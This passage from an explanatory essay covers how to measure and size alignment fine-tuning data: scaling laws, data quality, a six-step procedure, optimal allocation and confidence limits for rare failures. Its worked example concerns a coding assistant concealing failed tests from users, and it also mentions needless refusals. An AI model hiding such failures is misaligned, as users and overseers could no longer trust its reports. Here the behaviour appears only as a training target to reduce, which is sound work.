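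Hamidieh, Mackey and Alvarez-Melis (2026), in *Domain-Aware Scaling Laws Uncover Data Synergy*, tried to measure how much different types of pretraining text complement each other. They collected 52 open models with 70 million to 20 billion parameters, divided the models' training data into eight types, such as books, code and mathematics, and fitted a scaling law with an extra term for each pair of types. Each term adds "bonus" tokens to the effective amount of data. The scarcer type in the pair limits the bonus, so it is zero if either type is missing. The largest bonuses were for code with science and code with mathematics.

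These estimates describe associations among existing models. Hamidieh and colleagues acknowledge that the mixtures in their sample vary in only a few ways, which makes it hard to separate the effects of different types of text. This may be why their fit gives mathematics a coefficient of 1.34 on a programming test and code only 0.47. But they also trained new models on the mixtures their law predicted to be best and worst, and the models ranked as predicted. None of the eight types of text was alignment data.

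How far can pretraining replace fine-tuning data? Barnett (2024), in *An Empirical Study of Scaling Laws for Transfer*, fine-tuned 15 snapshots of a 2.8-billion-parameter model on different amounts of five kinds of data and fitted

loss = (A × p^−α + G) × f^−β + E

Here p is the number of pretraining steps and f is the amount of fine-tuning data. G is the transfer gap, the part of the bracket that remains after unlimited pretraining. For biographies from an invented universe, G was 2.57, and the pretraining term, A × p^−α, was 0.05 at the last snapshot, after 143,000 steps. Unlimited further pretraining would therefore lower the avoidable loss by only 2 per cent, the same reduction as 17 per cent more biographies would give. For recent mathematics papers, G was 0.17 and the pretraining term was 0.04. Unlimited further pretraining would lower the avoidable loss as much as having about 40 times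 as many papers, although this figure is very rough because β was only 0.06.

A developer's own rules for a model are probably more like the invented biographies than the mathematics papers, because a model can't learn from the web choices that the developer hasn't yet published. This is an inference, since Barnett measured loss on text, not behaviour. The multiplicative form is also uncertain. *When Scaling Meets LLM Finetuning* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2024) compared it with a formula that adds a pretraining term and a fine-tuning term. The two had almost the same average error on held-out translation results, 0.0068 and 0.0069.

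Not all web text is a complement to alignment data, since some of it, such as stories about deceptive AI systems, works against it.

### Quality for a given model, budget and use

If the value of data depends on what else the model has read, nobody can measure it one document at a time. Xie's *What is data quality?* argues that quality is a property of the process that generates the data. The quality of a process is how well a model trained on its data does on the tasks people will use the model for, with the model, computing budget and training procedure held fixed.

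Xie reaches this definition by ruling out two others. If we score each document separately and the web contains a million copies of the highest-scoring one, selecting the million best documents gives us the same document a million times. Removing duplicates solves this problem, but a separate score for each document still can't reflect what else is in the dataset.

The other option is to score a whole dataset by training a model on it. This accounts for the combination of documents, but the score depends partly on which documents happened to be drawn. It also makes no use of the fact that datasets of different sizes from one source give results that follow a predictable curve. Xie therefore averages the score over many datasets that the same process could have produced. The process can include a rule that changes with the budget, such as a stricter filter when the developer plans to train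 on less text.

By this definition, an exchange rate from a training run holds only for the model and test used in that run. It also follows that the comparison to make before ordering data is between ways of producing examples, each with its own instructions, writers and checks. A few hundred examples from each are enough to start measuring.

Xie also discusses the objection that designing data to raise scores on certain tests amounts to training for those tests. Xie considers this less serious than it sounds, because what matters is how well the model serves its users, but recommends keeping a second set of tests that nobody used when designing the data. This precaution seems essential for safety data, since in the advice experiment the text most similar to the test did little to improve broader behaviour.

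### A procedure for sizing a dataset

A developer can combine these ideas into six steps.

1. **Fix the behaviour and the tolerated failure rate.** The developer should also set a limit for the opposite error, such as needless refusals. Without a limit on both, more safety data will always seem better.
2. **Write one held-out test for all sources.** It should cover many unrelated situations, and the people or models that write the training examples should not write the test. A second test should stay unused until the end.
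3. **Measure a learning curve for each source.** This means fine-tuning the intended model on several amounts of data, each two to four times the last, and recording the failure rate. If two sources may be complements, the developer should vary one while the other is present.
4. **Invert the curves.** For each amount of a cheaper source, the developer reads off the measured curves how much of the reference source gives the same failure rate, as in the calculation of fresh-token equivalence. Chai and Xiong left out the runs whose loss was higher than anything on the curve, and a developer should likewise report "out of range" instead of extrapolating.
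5. **Estimate the uncertainty by resampling whole groups.** If 40 annotators wrote the data, the developer draws 40 annotators at random, with some appearing twice and others not at all, and trains on everything those people wrote. Repeating this shows how much the result depends on who took part. With machine-written data, the groups are templates. Drawing single examples instead would make the result look far too certain.
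6. **Spend money where it reduces failures most.** The developer compares how much the next thousand dollars would achieve with each source, buys from the best one, and measures again as its curve flattens.

Test questions also come in groups, so step 5 applies to the test too. *evalci* (2026), which describes a software library for comparing language models, cites *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) for the finding that standard errors can more than triple when the calculation accounts for repeated answers to the same question. If the standard error triples, the test's effective size is a ninth of its apparent size.

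The last step has a precise version in survey statistics, which Jerzy Neyman published in 1934. Suppose a population has several groups, and group h has population share W, standard deviation S and cost c per interview. With n interviews, it contributes W²S²/n to the variance of the national average. One more interview lowers this by about W²S²/n², or W²S²/(c × n²) per dollar. If this amount differed between two groups, moving a dollar from one to the other would improve the survey, so at the best allocation it is equal everywhere. This gives

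n proportional to W × S / √c

and a group whose interviews cost four times as much gets half as many.

Failure rates usually fall more slowly than a variance. If a situation type makes up a share w of the test, each of its examples costs c, and its failure rate falls as a/n^β with n examples, the same argument gives n proportional to (w × a/c)^(1/(1 + β)). With β = 0.5, a type whose examples cost four times as much gets about 40 per cent as many, other things being equal. The formula assumes that examples of one type do not affect failures on another, which is often untrue of refusals.

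The calculation should include the cost of checking the data. According to *Alignment Pretraining*, generating about a billion tokens of synthetic documents cost about $500. Having people read that many tokens would cost far more, as would a large training run.

### An example with invented numbers

Suppose a developer wants a coding assistant to tell users when its program fails a test, instead of hiding the failure. The developer will tolerate concealment in at most 4 per cent of a set of difficult scenarios. Experts can write examples for $20 each, and a language model can write them for $1 each, including a quick check by a person. The numbers are invented.

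| Examples | Failure rate with expert examples | Failure rate with model-written examples | Worth in expert examples | Cost of each further expert example replaced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 250 | 16% | 20% | out of range | |
| 1,000 | 8% | 12.5% | 410 | |
| 2,000 | 5.66% | 10.3% | 600 | $5 |
| 4,000 | 4% | 8.75% | 840 | $9 |
| 8,000 | not tried | 7.65% | 1,090 | $16 |
| 16,000 | not tried | 6.88% | 1,350 | $31 |

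The fourth column comes from interpolating between the expert results on logarithmic scales. One expert example matches about 2.4 model-written examples when there are 1,000 model-written examples, and about 12 when there are 16,000. The model-written curve is levelling off at 5 per cent, so the developer can't reach the target with model-written examples alone. It could reach the target with 4,000 expert examples alone, which would cost $80,000.

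The last column shows when to stop buying model-written examples. Going from 4,000 to 8,000 costs about $16 for each expert example replaced, which is less than the $20 an expert charges. Going from 8,000 to 16,000 costs $31 for each one replaced. The developer therefore plans to use 8,000 model-written examples, equivalent to 1,090 expert examples, and 2,900 examples written by experts. Together they are equivalent to about 4,000 expert examples and cost $66,000.

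The model-written examples come from 40 templates. The developer resamples the templates ten times and finds that the 8,000 examples are worth between 700 and 1,500 expert ones. They would replace at least $14,000 of expert work for $8,000, so the purchase as a whole is sound. It is much less certain that the second 4,000 were worth buying.

Adding 1,090 to 2,900 assumes that the sources are substitutes and that the developer weights them well. Jain and colleagues' formula can be used to check this. With β = 0.5, it predicts a failure rate of 4.7 per cent for the 2,900 expert examples alone. Adding the model-written examples, at a cost of $8,000, lowers the predicted rate to 3.8 per cent if they get a little over a third of the total weight, but raises it to 5.0 per cent if all 10,900 examples count equally. Before placing the full order, the developer should train on a smaller version of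 the planned mixture and see whether the result matches the prediction.

### Rare failures

A tolerated failure rate of 4 per cent is easy to test, but for some behaviours a developer may accept only one failure in 1,000 or fewer. Suppose the true failure rate is p and the model passes n independent tests without a failure. The chance of this is (1 − p)^n. The largest p that would still produce such a clean result at least 5 per cent of the time satisfies

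(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = −3.0, and since ln(1 − p) is close to −p when p is small,

p ≈ 3/n

If n tests produce no failures, the upper limit on the failure rate is about 3/n at 95 per cent confidence. After 300 clean tests the failure rate could still be 1 per cent, and a limit of one in 1,000 requires 3,000 clean tests. A single failure among the n tests raises the limit to about 4.7/n. If an automatic judge misses a tenth of the failures, a clean result only supports a limit of about 3.3/n.

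Clustered tests support a weaker claim. Suppose the developer makes 3,000 prompts by filling in 30 templates 100 times each, and the intraclass correlation is 0.1. The design effect is 1 + 99 × 0.1 = 10.9, so the prompts are equivalent to about 275 independent ones and the limit is roughly 1.1 per cent instead of 0.1. If all prompts from a template always succeeded or failed together, there would be only 30 independent tests and the limit would be about 10 per cent. The developer can't estimate the correlation from a clean result, because every prompt passed, and has to use an earlier version of the model that sometimes failed.

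Low failure rates also make learning curves hard to measure. At one failure in 1,000, a test with 3,000 prompts produces three failures on average, and a dataset that halved the failure rate would reduce that to one or two. Chance alone causes differences of that size. The developer therefore has to compare datasets on harder scenarios, where failures are common, and use the large test only to check the final model. This assumes that the dataset that works best on hard scenarios also works best on ordinary ones.

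The 3/n limit applies to situations drawn at random from the same source as the tests. Someone trying to make the model fail does not choose prompts at random, and can try thousands of variations on whichever comes closest to working.
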